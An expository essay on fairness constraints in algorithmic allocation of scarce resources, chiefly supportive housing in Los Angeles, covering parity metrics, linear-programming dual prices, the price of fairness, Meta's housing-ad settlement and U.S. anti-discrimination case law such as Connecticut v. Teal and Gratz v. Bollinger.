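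Faithfulness matters because a city has more control over its recommendations than over who moves in. Los Angeles caseworkers have described Black clients who were recommended for housing but could not find a landlord willing to take them. Suppose the hypothetical city recommends 60 members of group A and 40 members of group B for its 100 homes, which is 10% of each group. If landlords accept 90% of those from A and 60% of those from B, 54 people from A and 24 from B move in. The allocation rates are then 9% and 6%, an impact ratio of 0.67. To fill the homes at equal rates, the city would have to recommend about 67 people from each group, or 11% of A and 17% of B. The city cannot equalize both recommendation rates and allocation rates while landlords accept the two groups at different rates.

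All four definitions have conditional versions, which compare people who have the same value of an accepted factor, such as the risk score. Jo and colleagues often prefer the conditional version for recommendations and allocation, because otherwise a city could meet its target by housing the least vulnerable members of each group. For outcomes they prefer the unconditional version, because they see outcome parity as a way to repair earlier discrimination. If more Black people than white people are at high risk, equal results among people with the same score would still leave Black people worse off overall.

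That is a much larger duty than disparate impact law imposes, because it makes the housing agency responsible for everything that put one group at higher risk before anyone applied. A legislature could reasonably give an agency that duty, but the agency may not have enough homes to fulfill it.

### When equal shares give equal results

Suppose that without help, 60% of group A and 50% of group B would stay housed. The table shows what happens if the city distributes its 100 homes in different ways, always choosing the people in each group who would gain most.

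| Allocation | Homes for A and B | A who stay housed | B who stay housed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 0 and 0 | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| Ranking by gain | 75 and 25 | 66.25% | 53.1% | 13.1 |
| Equal allocation rates | 60 and 40 | 65% | 54.6% | 10.4 |
| Every home to group B | 0 and 100 | 60% | 59.75% | 0.25 |

Under equal allocation rates, group A's 60 homes all go to people who gain 0.50 and keep 30 more people housed, or 5% of the group. Group B has only 25 such people, so its other 15 homes go to people who gain 0.40. Its 40 homes keep 18.5 more people housed, or 4.6% of the group. Equal rates therefore slightly widen the original gap. Even if the city gave every home to group B, it would not quite catch up, and 11 fewer people in total would stay housed than under the ranking.

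Jo and colleagues' first proposition gives the general condition. Let *u* be the share of a group that would do well without help, *r* the allocation rate, and *τ* the average gain. The share that does well is then

*u* + *r* × *τ*.

If both groups have the same allocation rate, their results are equal only when

*r* × (*τ*_B − *τ*_A) = *u*_A − *u*_B.

The group that starts behind must gain exactly enough extra from each home to cancel its disadvantage. Jo and colleagues use the whole group's average gain for *τ*, which is right if the city holds a lottery within each group. A city that chooses people by their gain has to use the average gain among those it houses. Here that average is 0.50 for group A and 0.4625 for group B, so the left side is about −0.004, while the right side is 0.10.

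The condition is very hard to meet when homes are scarce. If a home never makes anyone worse off, the difference in gains cannot exceed 1, so the left side cannot exceed *r*. With homes for a tenth of applicants, equal allocation rates could close a gap of at most ten percentage points, and could close one that large only if every home given to group B moved someone from certain homelessness to certain housing while the homes given to group A had no benefit.

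### What more information can do

Many communities allocate housing by risk score, so Jo and colleagues asked whether a good enough score would solve the problem. They assumed that people with the same score are equally likely to do well without help, whichever group they belong to. Treating people with the same score alike will still usually leave unequal results, because the score measures how badly someone would do without a home, which can differ from how much a home would help.

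Even if the city also knows the gains, the gap may be too wide to close. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another would do well without help, and that 40% of the first group and 80% of the second are at high risk. A home raises a high-risk person's chance of doing well by 0.40 in either group. If the city houses every high-risk person and nobody else, it raises the first group's rate by 16 points and the second's by 32. The rates become 76% and 72%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 4. Housing low-risk people as well would widen the gap again, since most of them belong to the first group.

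Jo and colleagues proved that a policy using estimates of gain alongside risk can always narrow the gap at least as much as one using risk alone, and sometimes more. It can always do at least as well because a city can ignore the estimates of gain. But they proved only that a fairer policy exists. A city may use the same estimates to maximise total benefit and widen the gap, as the hypothetical city does when it ranks people by gain. Jo and colleagues also acknowledge that prioritising gain can mean passing over the most vulnerable people.

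Adding other features, such as age or health, can narrow the gap further for the same reason. Group status helps most, because a rule that uses it does not have to rely on proxies. Such a rule can close the gap completely if the worse-off group's average gain is at least as large as the gap without help. Group B meets this condition, with an average gain of 32 points and a gap of 10, but the condition does not account for capacity. Closing the gap in the hypothetical city would take 104 homes, all for group B. Jo and colleagues note that using group status is usually prohibited.

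All these results assume that an agency can change outcomes only by choosing who receives a home. In Los Angeles, some of the inequality in outcomes seems to come from the housing itself. The California Policy Lab's *Report Finds and Explores Anti-Black Racial Inequities in Who Returns to Homelessness* (2021) covers supportive housing between 2010 and 2019 and finds that Black residents were 39% more likely than white residents to return to homelessness. The difference was still 19% after adjusting for personal characteristics, past homelessness, type of housing and programme. Black residents described unsafe buildings, unanswered complaints and constant turnover of case managers, and staff said landlords discriminated in enforcing leases. An algorithm that had to equalise outcomes would compensate by sending more Black applicants to the same buildings. It would be better to fix the buildings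 and the lease enforcement, but no constraint on the allocation can express that option.

Policymakers disagree about which of the two kinds of parity to choose. Johnston and colleagues interviewed 13 policymakers in Los Angeles and showed them two allocation policies that Tang and colleagues had computed from local records. One policy equalized rates of supportive housing by race, and the other equalized rates of leaving homelessness. One policymaker preferred equal allocation because a model of outcomes is trained on past decisions, which may have given some groups very little. Another objected to equal allocation because not everyone needs supportive housing.

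The city may also not know the outcomes. One interviewee said that agencies record a client as housed and rarely check whether the placement worked. LAHSA's return rates cover only people who left the programme and then came back to a shelter or an outreach team, so they miss anyone who became homeless in another county. A city in this position can check parity in allocation from its existing files, but it would have to start collecting new records to check parity in outcomes.

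### Better off than what?

Suppose a city has good records of outcomes. It still needs a baseline, because "doing well" can mean doing better than with the least help available or doing nearly as well as with the most. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs Between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, study systems that offer several services. For each person, let *u* be the chance of a good result with the service received, *u*_min the chance with the least helpful service and *u*_max the chance with the most helpful one. They define

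improvement = *u* − *u*_min and regret = *u*_max − *u*.

Fairness could mean equal average improvement across groups or equal average regret. For any one person, the two add up to *u*_max − *u*_min, the largest difference that the choice of service can make to that person. If this spread is larger on average in one group, the groups cannot be equal on both measures. Mashiat and colleagues proved that some policies will then favour one group by improvement and the other by regret, unless every possible policy favours the same group by improvement.

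The hypothetical city's policy of equal allocation rates is one of them. Here *u*_min is the chance without a home and *u*_max the chance with one. Average improvement is 5.0 points in group A and 4.6 in group B, so A gains more. Average regret is 27.9 points in A and 27.6 in B, so B loses less relative to its best possible outcome. The differences are small, but an official could truthfully say that the allocation favours either group, depending on the measure.

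Larger differences appear in real records. Mashiat and colleagues combined data on 3,375 homeless households in one American metropolitan area between 2007 and 2014 with a model's estimates of each household's chance of avoiding a return within two years. The choice among emergency shelter, rapid re-housing and transitional housing (up to two years with intensive support) changed this estimated chance by an average of 7 percentage points for households without children and 4 points for those with children. The caseworkers' decisions favoured households without children by 1.3 points when measured by improvement, but favoured households with children by 1.6 points when measured by regret. Black men did better than white men by improvement and worse by regret.

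Dividing instead of subtracting can also change the answer. Suppose one person's chance rises from 0.20 to 0.40 and another's rises from 0.50 to 0.75. The second person has the larger increase if we subtract (0.25 against 0.20), but the first does if we divide (2 against 1.5). Mashiat and colleagues call the ratio to the worst service "gain" and the ratio to the best service "shortfall", and find similar conflicts between the two.

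A policy that maximises total benefit can also favour a group just because its members' results vary more. In one simulation, two groups had the same average results from each of three services, but individual results varied more in one group. Total benefit was highest when 65% of that group received their most helpful service, compared with 46% of the other, because the people with the most to gain were concentrated in the more varied group.

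When housing is scarce, improvement is usually the better measure of what a programme has achieved, because nobody could have given every applicant the best service. Regret is more useful as evidence of unmet need, and the city should seek more of the right kind of help for groups with high regret.

### An unequal test before favourable totals

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a dispute about the stage at which equality is measured. Connecticut considered candidates for permanent posts as welfare supervisors only if they first passed a written exam. Of the 48 black candidates, 54.17% passed, compared with 79.54% of the 259 white candidates. The black pass rate was therefore 68% of the white rate, even though the state had set a low pass mark, apparently to reduce the disparity. Four black employees who had done the job provisionally for almost two years failed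 the exam and sued.

About a month before the trial, the state promoted 11 black candidates and 35 white ones from the list of people who had passed the exam. This was 22.9% of the black candidates who had taken it and 13.5% of the white ones. The state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence, since black candidates were promoted at about 1.7 times the white rate.

The Court disagreed, five votes to four. Justice Brennan relied on *Manhart*'s focus on the individual and wrote that an employer cannot make up for excluding some black employees by treating others well. The state could still win by showing that the exam measured skills the job required, but its totals did not excuse it from showing this.

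Justice Powell, dissenting, thought this confused two kinds of claim. The four employees had used group figures to show that the exam was discriminatory, and he thought the state should be able to answer with group figures for the whole process. The objection is strong because the employees would have had no case without the group's pass rate. But the state's figures showed that black candidates as a group had not lost promotions, which did not answer the four employees' complaint that an exam nobody had justified kept them from competing for one.

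Constraining total allocation rates amounts to accepting Connecticut's position. Suppose the hypothetical city starts with a questionnaire that 50% of group A and 30% of group B pass, a ratio of 0.6. The questionnaire wrongly screens out 15 of the 25 members of B who would gain most from a home. The city then gives 60 homes to A and 40 to B, choosing only from those who passed. Both groups' final rates are 10%, which satisfies any limit on the gap between them, but the 15 people are still homeless and B's homes have gone to other members of the group.

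The agencies that wrote the four-fifths rule also looked at totals. Under their Guidelines, they would usually take no enforcement action over one part of a hiring process if the process as a whole had no adverse impact. They described this as a use of their discretion and said that a rejected individual could still sue, so favourable totals cannot show that every step in a programme is justified.

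*Teal*'s reach beyond employment is less certain because housing and lending statutes have their own wording. The majority relied on a clause of Title VII about limiting and classifying employees, and conceded in a footnote that the clause about refusing to hire, taken alone, might support a focus on the overall result.

Powell also pointed out that an employer could get around the decision by counting the exam score as one factor in an overall judgement instead of using the exam as a barrier. On his reading, a rejected candidate would then have a claim only if the final decisions were unequal. Many allocation algorithms already work this way, adding dozens of features into one score. A question that lowers group B's scores by ten points may do as much harm as a failed exam, but it has no separate pass rate to compare. An auditor can still look for this harm by removing the question, rerunning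 the allocation and seeing who gains or loses a home.

Los Angeles has moved in the opposite direction. LAHSA used to rank people by their survey scores, so a low score put someone further down the list. The new eligibility rule makes the score more like Connecticut's exam, so the survey's pass rates by race are worth checking separately, no matter how evenly the city distributes the homes.

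## Solving the constrained problem and counting its cost

A city that has decided which stage to equalise still has to find the best allocation within the limit, and officials will want to know how much the limit reduces the benefit. If the limit applies to allocation rates, standard software can calculate both.

### The linear programme

A linear programme maximises a weighted sum of quantities, subject to limits that are also weighted sums. The quantities here are the applicants' chances of a home, *pᵢ*. With parity in allocation added, the city's problem is to

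maximise *p₁b₁* + *p₂b₂* + … + *pₙbₙ*

subject to

*p₁* + *p₂* + … + *pₙ* ≤ *K* (capacity),

−*ε* ≤ *r*_A − *r*_B ≤ *ε* (parity),

0 ≤ *pᵢ* ≤ 1 for every applicant.

Group A's rate is the sum of its members' chances divided by 600, so the parity limit has the right form. The four-fifths rule also has this form when the city writes it as *r*_B − 0.8*r*_A ≥ 0. A city that chooses the chances directly therefore does not need the covariance that Zafar and colleagues used in place of the ratio.

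With *ε* at zero, the solution for the hypothetical city is again 60 homes for group A and 40 for group B, with a total gain of 48.5 instead of 50. Under the four-fifths rule, the exact solution is 65.2 homes for A and 34.8 for B. The city could hold a lottery for the last home, or round to 65 and 35, which gives a total gain of 49.

The software may also report that no solution exists. This would happen if the hypothetical city required exact parity in outcomes, which is impossible with 100 homes.

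### What a dual price measures

Along with the solution, the software returns a *dual price* for each limit, which is how much the total would rise, per unit, if the city loosened that limit slightly.

Under exact parity, if the city found ten more homes, it would have to give six to group A and four to group B to keep the rates equal. The six would go to people who gain 0.50 each and the four to people who gain 0.40 each, which adds 3.0 + 1.6 = 4.6 to the total. The dual price of the capacity limit is therefore 0.46, the average gain per additional home.

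The parity limit also lowers the total. If the city allowed a gap of one percentage point in A's favour, it could move 2.4 homes from B to A. Each home moved replaces a gain of 0.40 with one of 0.50, so each point of permitted gap keeps 0.24 more people housed. The plain ranking has a gap of 6.25 points, and 6.25 × 0.24 is 1.5, the whole difference between 50 and 48.5. An official can use the figure of 0.24 per point to discuss how large a gap to allow.

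A dual price is also an opportunity cost, because it measures what the next applicant would have gained from a home that went to someone else. Without a parity limit, the city can therefore stop ranking applicants and house anyone whose gain exceeds the price. Any price between 0.40 and 0.50 selects the same 100 people.

### From prices to cut-offs

Tang and colleagues use dual prices to work out the best policy under a parity limit. They remove the limits and charge the city for breaking them. Let *μ* be the charge for each home and *γ* the charge for a gap in A's favour (*γ* is negative if the limit has to hold B back instead). The city then maximises

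(1/*n*) × (sum of *pᵢbᵢ*) − *μ* × (sum of *pᵢ* − *K*)/*n* − *γ* × (*r*_A − *r*_B).

Housing one member of A uses one home and raises *r*_A by 1/*n*_A, where *n*_A is the number of applicants in A. Housing one member of B uses one home and raises *r*_B by 1/*n*_B, which narrows the gap. Collecting everything that multiplies a person's chance *pᵢ* gives

(*pᵢ*/*n*) × [*bᵢ* − *μ* − (*n*/*n*_A)*γ*] for a member of A,

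(*pᵢ*/*n*) × [*bᵢ* − *μ* + (*n*/*n*_B)*γ*] for a member of B.

The city can now consider each person separately. It should house everyone whose bracket is positive and refuse everyone whose bracket is negative. The result is a group-specific cut-off:

cut-off for A = *μ* + (*n*/*n*_A)*γ*,

cut-off for B = *μ* − (*n*/*n*_B)*γ*.

Under parity, the last home in group A goes to someone who gains 0.50 and the last in group B to someone who gains 0.40, so these are the cut-offs. With *n*/*n*_A at 1.67 and *n*/*n*_B at 2.5, the two equations give *μ* = 0.46 and *γ* = 0.024. Both cut-offs start from *μ*, and the parity limit adds 0.04 for group A and subtracts 0.06 for group B. B's adjustment is larger because the group is smaller, so each home changes its rate by more.

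These prices also prove that the city cannot do better. At 0.46 each, the 100 homes are worth 46. Nobody in A gains more than A's cut-off, but 25 people in B each gain 0.10 more than B's, which adds 2.5. By the theory of linear programming, no allocation with equal rates can exceed the sum of 48.5.

The cut-offs don't determine who gets a home among people tied at them. In group A, 75 people tied at the cut-off of 0.50 compete for 60 homes, so a lottery would give each an 80% chance. In group B, 40 people tied at 0.40 compete for 15 homes, so each would have a 37.5% chance. The four-fifths rule produces the same cut-offs but changes these chances to about 87% and 25%. Tang and colleagues assume that gains vary continuously, so ties almost never occur and their policy needs no lottery.

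The loss of 1.5 is the difference between two larger changes. To achieve parity, the city refuses 15 people in group A who would each gain 0.50 and houses 15 in group B who would each gain 0.40. On average, 7.5 fewer members of A stay housed and 6 more members of B do. The people refused could point out that the city would have housed them if they had belonged to group B, and a court might find this unlawful.

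For parity in outcomes, Tang and colleagues' derivation produces a multiplier instead of an added amount. The city multiplies each person's estimated chance of a good result by a weight for that person's group, which is above 1 if the group is behind. When the only choice is between a home and no home, a person receives one if

(group weight) × *bᵢ* > *μ*.

For example, a weight of 1.25 and a price of 0.50 would lower that group's cut-off to 0.40. The adjustment is larger for people who would gain more from housing, because housing them does more to close the gap in results.

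The method also works when there are several kinds of help, each with its own price. Suppose a woman's chance of staying housed is 0.80 with supportive housing, 0.70 with temporary help with rent and 0.50 with neither. If the prices are 0.25, 0.10 and 0, subtracting each price from the matching chance gives 0.55, 0.60 and 0.50. Help with rent scores highest, so she joins the queue for it. Supportive housing would do more for her, but someone else is likely to need it more. Under a parity limit, the city would adjust the price of each kind of help separately for each group.

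### A small price in Los Angeles

The *price of fairness* is the total benefit lost when a designer adds a fairness constraint. In the hypothetical city, parity reduces total benefit by 1.5 out of 50, or 3%, and the four-fifths rule reduces it by 2%. Some researchers instead divide the total benefit without the constraint by the total benefit with it, which gives prices of about 1.03 and 1.02, where 1 means that no benefit is lost.

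Tang and colleagues estimated how much the fairness constraints would worsen outcomes in Los Angeles, using the records of 63,764 people whom the homelessness system assessed between 2015 and 2019. They calculated the dual variables from people assessed through 2017, then applied the policies to people assessed in 2018 and 2019. There was enough rapid re-housing for 14.2% of people and enough supportive housing for 8.7%. A good outcome meant no recorded return to a shelter or a street outreach team within two years.

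| Policy | Good outcomes |
|---|---|
| No housing for anyone | 54.25% |
| Historical decisions | 59.46% |
| Cut-offs on the vulnerability score | 59.80% |
| Dual prices, no fairness constraint | 62.53% |
| Dual prices, minority priority in allocation | 62.51% |
| Dual prices, minority priority in outcomes | 62.53% |
| Dual prices with perfect foresight | 63.45% |

Minority priority in allocation requires each non-white group to be at least as likely as white people to receive each kind of housing. Adding this constraint to the policy lowered the share of people leaving homelessness by 0.02 percentage points, or two people in every 10,000. The unconstrained policy improved on the historical decisions by 3.07 points, which Tang and colleagues put at about 500 more people leaving homelessness each year. The agency could therefore adopt the constraint and still do much better than before.

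The constraint probably had little effect on overall outcomes because it required only a small change in the allocation. The unconstrained policy gave Black people supportive housing at only a slightly lower rate than white people, and its gaps for the other groups were similar to the historical ones. Minority priority also lets minority groups receive more than white people, so the result doesn't show how much exact parity would worsen outcomes.

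Tang and colleagues used statistical models to estimate the outcomes of help that people had not received. They found that the models' predicted probabilities matched the observed results about equally well across racial groups, except in a small category of "other" groups. They also assume that the records contain everything relevant that case managers knew when they made their decisions, which is doubtful because case managers meet people face to face.

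The recorded outcomes also had to be corrected. The data showed people entering shelters soon after they had supposedly moved into supportive housing, and staff explained that the recorded move-in dates were often too early. Tang and colleagues therefore started the two-year period 100 days after the recorded date. Given errors of this size, a difference of 0.02 points means only that the loss from the fairness constraints was too small to detect.

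The most vulnerable people also tended to benefit most from housing, so the policy of ranking people by gain gave them priority without a rule requiring it, despite the common worry that such a ranking would neglect them.

### When one group is harder to predict

Other fairness constraints can eliminate nearly all of the benefit. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, study what happens when an allocator's predictions of who will benefit are much more accurate for one group than for another. Such gaps are common. For example, patients with long medical histories are easier to assess than those with short ones, and established researchers are easier to assess than new ones.

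Equal opportunity gives people who would benefit from the resource the same chance of receiving it, whatever their group. Max-min fairness maximises the number of successful allocations per member in the group where that number is lowest. The two rules lead to the same allocation if the same share of each group would benefit and the resource is so scarce that any group could use more of it.

An extreme example shows how large this loss can be. Suppose a clinic has 100 specialist appointments for two groups of 1,000 people each, and 100 people in each group have a disease. Detailed records identify everyone with the disease in one group, but the other group's records give no information about who has it. The clinic would find the most cases by giving all 100 appointments to the first group, since each would go to someone with the disease.

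Under equal opportunity, patients in both groups must have the same chance of an appointment. To reach a tenth of the patients in the poorly recorded group, the clinic must see a tenth of the whole group. The solution gives that group about 91 appointments and the other about 9. About 9 patients in each group then see a specialist, so the total falls from 100 to about 18. If only 10 people in each group had the disease and the clinic had 10 appointments, the total would fall from 10 to about 0.2. The loss can come arbitrarily close to 100% of the best total, which is what Bachmat and Livni Navon mean when they call the price unbounded.

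Parity in allocation cannot reduce the benefit this much. At worst, the unconstrained ranking gives every unit to one group. Under parity, that group still gets a share of the units equal to its share of the applicants. Those units go to its best candidates first, so they preserve at least that share of the benefit. With two groups of equal size, parity preserves at least half the benefit. In the clinic, it would give each group 50 appointments and reach 50 + 5 = 55 patients.

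Equal opportunity can be the stricter rule, contrary to the common assumption that it is milder because it takes need into account. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that when one group has more high-scoring members at every level above some score, max-min fairness gives the other group at least as high an allocation rate. The allocator is worse at identifying need in the less predictable group, so the rule compensates by giving that group more units, most of which go to members who don't need them.

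They propose two alternatives with a bounded price. *Proportional fairness* maximises

*w*_A × log *u*_A + *w*_B × log *u*_B,

where *w* is a group's share of the population and *u* its number of successful allocations per member. Because of the logarithm, a percentage change in a group's successes counts the same whether the group has many or few. With equal groups, the allocator moves a unit only if it raises one group's successes by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that, if the predictions are accurate on average, this rule keeps at least half of the best possible total for two groups of equal size.

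Their other proposal, *achievable equal opportunity*, ignores people whom the allocator could not have found in any case. It requires

*u*_A/*a*_A = *u*_B/*a*_B,

where *a* is the number of successes per member that the group would have if it received the entire supply. With *m* groups, this rule keeps at least 1/*m* of the best total. In the clinic, the whole supply would reach 100 patients in the well-recorded group and 10 in the other. Both proposals give each group 50 appointments and reach 55 patients, as parity does.

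The difference is smaller in a less extreme simulation, in which about 23 people in 10,000 would benefit and there are enough units for 100. Choosing the people with the highest predictions gives every unit to the better-predicted group and reaches 1.6 of the 23 on average. Equal opportunity gives that group about a quarter of the units and reaches 1.1. Proportional fairness splits the units about equally and reaches 1.3. The paper describes these as counts per 1,000 people, but its probabilities imply 10,000. In another simulation, with enough units for 15% of people and a different pattern of predictions, max-min fairness reduces the total by about 8% instead of 31%.

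One drawback of achievable equal opportunity is that when an agency keeps poor records on a group, it can achieve less for that group, so the rule requires less of it. Under ordinary equal opportunity, poor records at least lead to worse results for everyone. If the agency can improve its records, the size of that loss is a reason to do so before weakening the constraint.

This is consistent with the result from Los Angeles, where Tang and colleagues constrained allocation rates and average outcomes but did not require equal chances for the people who would benefit.

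### When demand is uncertain

So far the allocator has known who was applying, but often it has to place a resource before the need arises, as when a health service assigns doctors to regions. In *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2019) ask how much utilization is lost if a person in need must have about the same chance of help everywhere.

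Their example has two villages and two generators, each of which can power one house after a storm. In any week, there is a 40% chance that two houses in the first village lose power and a 70% chance that three houses in the second do. If both generators go to the second village, they power 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 houses on average, but the first village gets no help. With one generator in each village, the average falls to 1.1. A house in the first village that loses power then has a 50% chance of help, compared with 33% in the second.

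A lottery can make the chances exactly equal. If the planners place one generator in each village 80% of the time and both in the second village the rest of the time, a house in need has a 40% chance of help in either place. The lottery powers 1.16 houses on average, so the price of fairness is 1.4/1.16, or about 1.21. The fixed split of one each is less fair and powers fewer houses.

Donahue and Kleinberg let the chances of help differ by at most *α* between any two groups. If the planners can divide the resource or use lotteries, the price of fairness is at most 1/*α*. They can start with the allocation that helps the most people and, wherever the chance of help exceeds *α*, reduce the supply until the chance is exactly *α*. All chances then lie between 0 and *α*, so no two differ by more than *α*. A group whose chance fell to *α* started with a chance of at most 1, so it keeps at least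 a fraction *α* of the help it had. The planners can then distribute the units they took back without lowering the total or breaking the limit.

This guarantee is weak when the limit is strict. If *α* is ten percentage points, the price could be as high as 10, meaning a loss of 90%. If *α* is zero, the price has no upper limit, even if the planners receive several times the original supply. If they have to place whole units without a lottery, the price can be arbitrarily large for any *α* below 1.

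Such losses require unusual patterns of demand. Donahue and Kleinberg found that fairness causes no loss if every group's demand has the same shape and differs only in scale. This holds for exponential distributions, in which larger numbers become steadily less likely, and for Weibull distributions, a more flexible family, if the groups share a shape parameter. Suppose two regions have exponential demand averaging 100 and 50 patients, and there are 90 places. The plan that treats the most patients gives the regions 60 and 30 places, and patients in both have a 45% chance of treatment. For power-law distributions, in which rare surges can be enormous, fairness may cause some loss, but for a given number of groups the price of fairness stays below a fixed limit.

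A planner can therefore learn a lot about the price of fairness from past demand before choosing a limit. The model treats everyone in need within a region as interchangeable, so a city that ranks applicants by need would also have to consider how much each person gains, as in the linear programme.

### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta has adopted a constraint of this general kind under a legal settlement. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, and Meta's algorithm decides which of its members see the ad. In 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice accused Meta of violating the Fair Housing Act. According to the department's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, it alleged in its complaint that the algorithm introduced bias, so that the people who saw housing ads differed by sex and estimated race from those eligible to see them.

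Meta settled in June 2022 with a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act at the time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. Meta also agreed to build a Variance Reduction System to make the audience that sees an advertisement more like the audience eligible to see it. If women make up half of the eligible audience but only 40% of the people who see the advertisement, the system should reduce that difference. The comparison takes the advertiser's chosen audience as given, but the settlement also bars Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting options that directly describe or relate to protected attributes.

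In January 2023 the parties agreed on numerical targets, which Meta had to meet in stages. The targets set the share of advertisements that must stay within a limit. Guidehouse, the independent reviewer, reported the following first-period results for housing advertisements that Meta had displayed more than 1,000 times.

| Difference between eligible and actual audience | Required share of advertisements | Achieved share |
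|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% |

Meta met all four targets, with the smallest margin on the stricter target for race. Nearly a quarter of these advertisements still had a racial difference above 10%, which the agreement allowed. A linear programme that applied the 10% limit to each advertisement would have been much stricter than the rule the government accepted.

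The reviewer's calculations matched Meta's own figures exactly, but both relied on data that Meta supplied. The data used estimates of race, and Meta added random noise to protect users' privacy. In its review, Guidehouse used synthetic data to examine how sensitive the results were to the estimates and the noise. The compliance figures don't measure what was given up for fairness, such as how many interested people no longer saw an advertisement.

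Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced a plan to extend the system to advertisements for jobs and credit in the United States. Ebadolahi's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that the extension was in place by July 2025. The system constrains only advertisements that the advertisers themselves label as housing, employment or credit. Ebadolahi recommends that platforms ask users which economic opportunities they want to see, instead of judging for themselves what is relevant to each user.

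A letter from the U.S. Department of Justice to the court set 27 June 2026 as the end of the settlement's original term. Meta is no longer obliged under that term to meet the targets for housing advertisements, although the Fair Housing Act still applies. The extension to job and credit advertisements was always voluntary.

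## When the correction itself counts as unequal treatment

To equalise its allocation rates, the hypothetical city has to refuse 15 members of group A whom its ranking would have housed. Suppose the two groups are racial groups and the 15 people sue. Their argument has four premises:

1. The best policy under a parity limit uses group-specific cut-offs.
2. Such cut-offs classify people by race.
3. A government that classifies people by race must satisfy strict scrutiny.
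4. Few allocations satisfy it.

If all four are true, a city that closes a racial gap in the most efficient way will usually break the law.

### The price of avoiding group cut-offs

The first premise follows from the optimisation only when the limit changes the allocation. With 165 homes, the hypothetical city's ratio is 0.98, so a single cut-off would meet the four-fifths rule. A city may also find a better model that narrows the gap without using group membership.

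Without a better model, the city can still reach parity with a blind policy, but it loses more benefit than with group-specific cut-offs. A blind policy has to give everyone with the same expected gain the same chance of a home. The best blind policy that equalises the two rates houses about 59% of the people who would gain 0.50 and 63% of those who would gain 0.40. Group A gets 60 homes and group B gets 40, for a total gain of 45.9, compared with 48.5 under group-specific cut-offs and 50 under the plain ranking.

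This blind policy gives a better chance to people who would benefit *less*, because group B has 40 of the 65 applicants in the second class. The city could hardly explain the policy without mentioning group B, and a court might then ask about the city's purpose, as in a dispute over school admissions in Montgomery County, Maryland.

### What counts as a classification

Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, compare group-specific cut-offs to the points system in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003). The University of Michigan scored applicants out of 150 and gave 20 points to those from underrepresented minorities. The Supreme Court struck the system down. The comparison is sound because lowering group B's cut-off from 0.50 to 0.40 has the same effect as adding 0.10 to the score of everyone in group B.

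On the same day, the Court upheld the Michigan law school's admissions policy, which considered race as part of a "holistic" review without assigning it a number. Some scholars have argued that an algorithm with hundreds of features resembles the law school's review, since race is only one factor among many. Ho and Xiang doubt that a court would agree. The points system also counted grades, test scores, essays and other factors, and an algorithm that considers race has to give it a numerical weight.

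Using race only to break ties still counts as unequal treatment. Seattle used race as a tiebreaker for places at oversubscribed high schools when a school's racial balance differed from the district's by more than ten percentage points. The Supreme Court rejected this in *Parents Involved in Community Schools v. Seattle School District No. 1* (2007). A city could choose by race among applicants who would benefit equally without reducing the total benefit, but it would be using race as a tiebreaker, as Seattle did.

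For some private organizations, the second premise is enough. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests by race or sex, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from basing decisions on race. An employer or bank that used group-specific cut-offs could break these laws even if no court applied strict scrutiny.

Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argues that much race-aware design isn't discrimination. Kim distinguishes racial classifications, which use a person's race to decide about that person, from race-consciousness, which means knowing about racial disparities and acting on them. The census collects data on race, and health officials use such data to decide where to put vaccine clinics. Courts don't normally apply strict scrutiny to either practice.

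Suppose an employer finds that its training data includes ratings from supervisors who scored Black employees lower than equally productive colleagues. Removing the ratings is race-conscious, but in Kim's view it doesn't discriminate against white employees, because they have no right to a measure that unfairly favours them. The same reasoning applies to gathering more data on a poorly recorded group, or predicting patients' illnesses instead of their costs.

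This reply allows a lot of useful work, but it does not protect a parity limit. Kim accepts that it would probably be unlawful to choose a fixed percentage of top scorers from each racial group, or to adjust scores until the results are proportional. The training-only methods, which use race to build a model but not to apply it, fall in between. They are easier to defend if the designer can give a reason for dropping each feature, such as unreliable data, and harder to defend if software removes features until the gap disappears.

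Kim also defends some models that use race when making predictions. For example, unstable housing may predict reoffending less well for minority defendants than for white ones. A model that includes race can weigh housing differently for each group, which may help some members of both groups and harm others. A person who does badly under this model would have to show that the designers would otherwise have built one that treated that person better. Since the designers could have built many different models, there is no obvious baseline for comparison.

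The baseline argument is persuasive for a complicated model built from scratch, but it doesn't help the hypothetical city, which already has a ranking. Each of the 75 members of group A in the top class could prove that parity would lower their chance of a home from 100% to 80%.

A court might also prefer a simpler test. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), Justice Gorsuch suggested finding a cause by changing "one thing at a time" to see whether the outcome changes. Kim replies that this test suits human decision-makers, and that with an algorithm one should ask what would have happened if its designers had chosen differently. But in *Manhart* the Court had already applied a similar test to a pension formula.

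### Strict scrutiny and scarce goods

The third premise is settled law for governments, even when a classification is meant to help a disadvantaged group. In *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989), the Supreme Court considered a city rule requiring main building contractors to subcontract at least 30% of each contract's value to minority-owned firms. Half of Richmond's residents were black, but minority-owned firms had won less than 1% of the city's main construction contracts.

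The Court held that Richmond had made the wrong comparison, because the relevant figure was the share of *qualified* firms that were minority-owned, which the city didn't know. In an allocation problem, the equivalent mistake is calculating rates with the wrong denominator. The plan also favoured Aleut and Inuit owners, although nobody had shown that Richmond had discriminated against either group.

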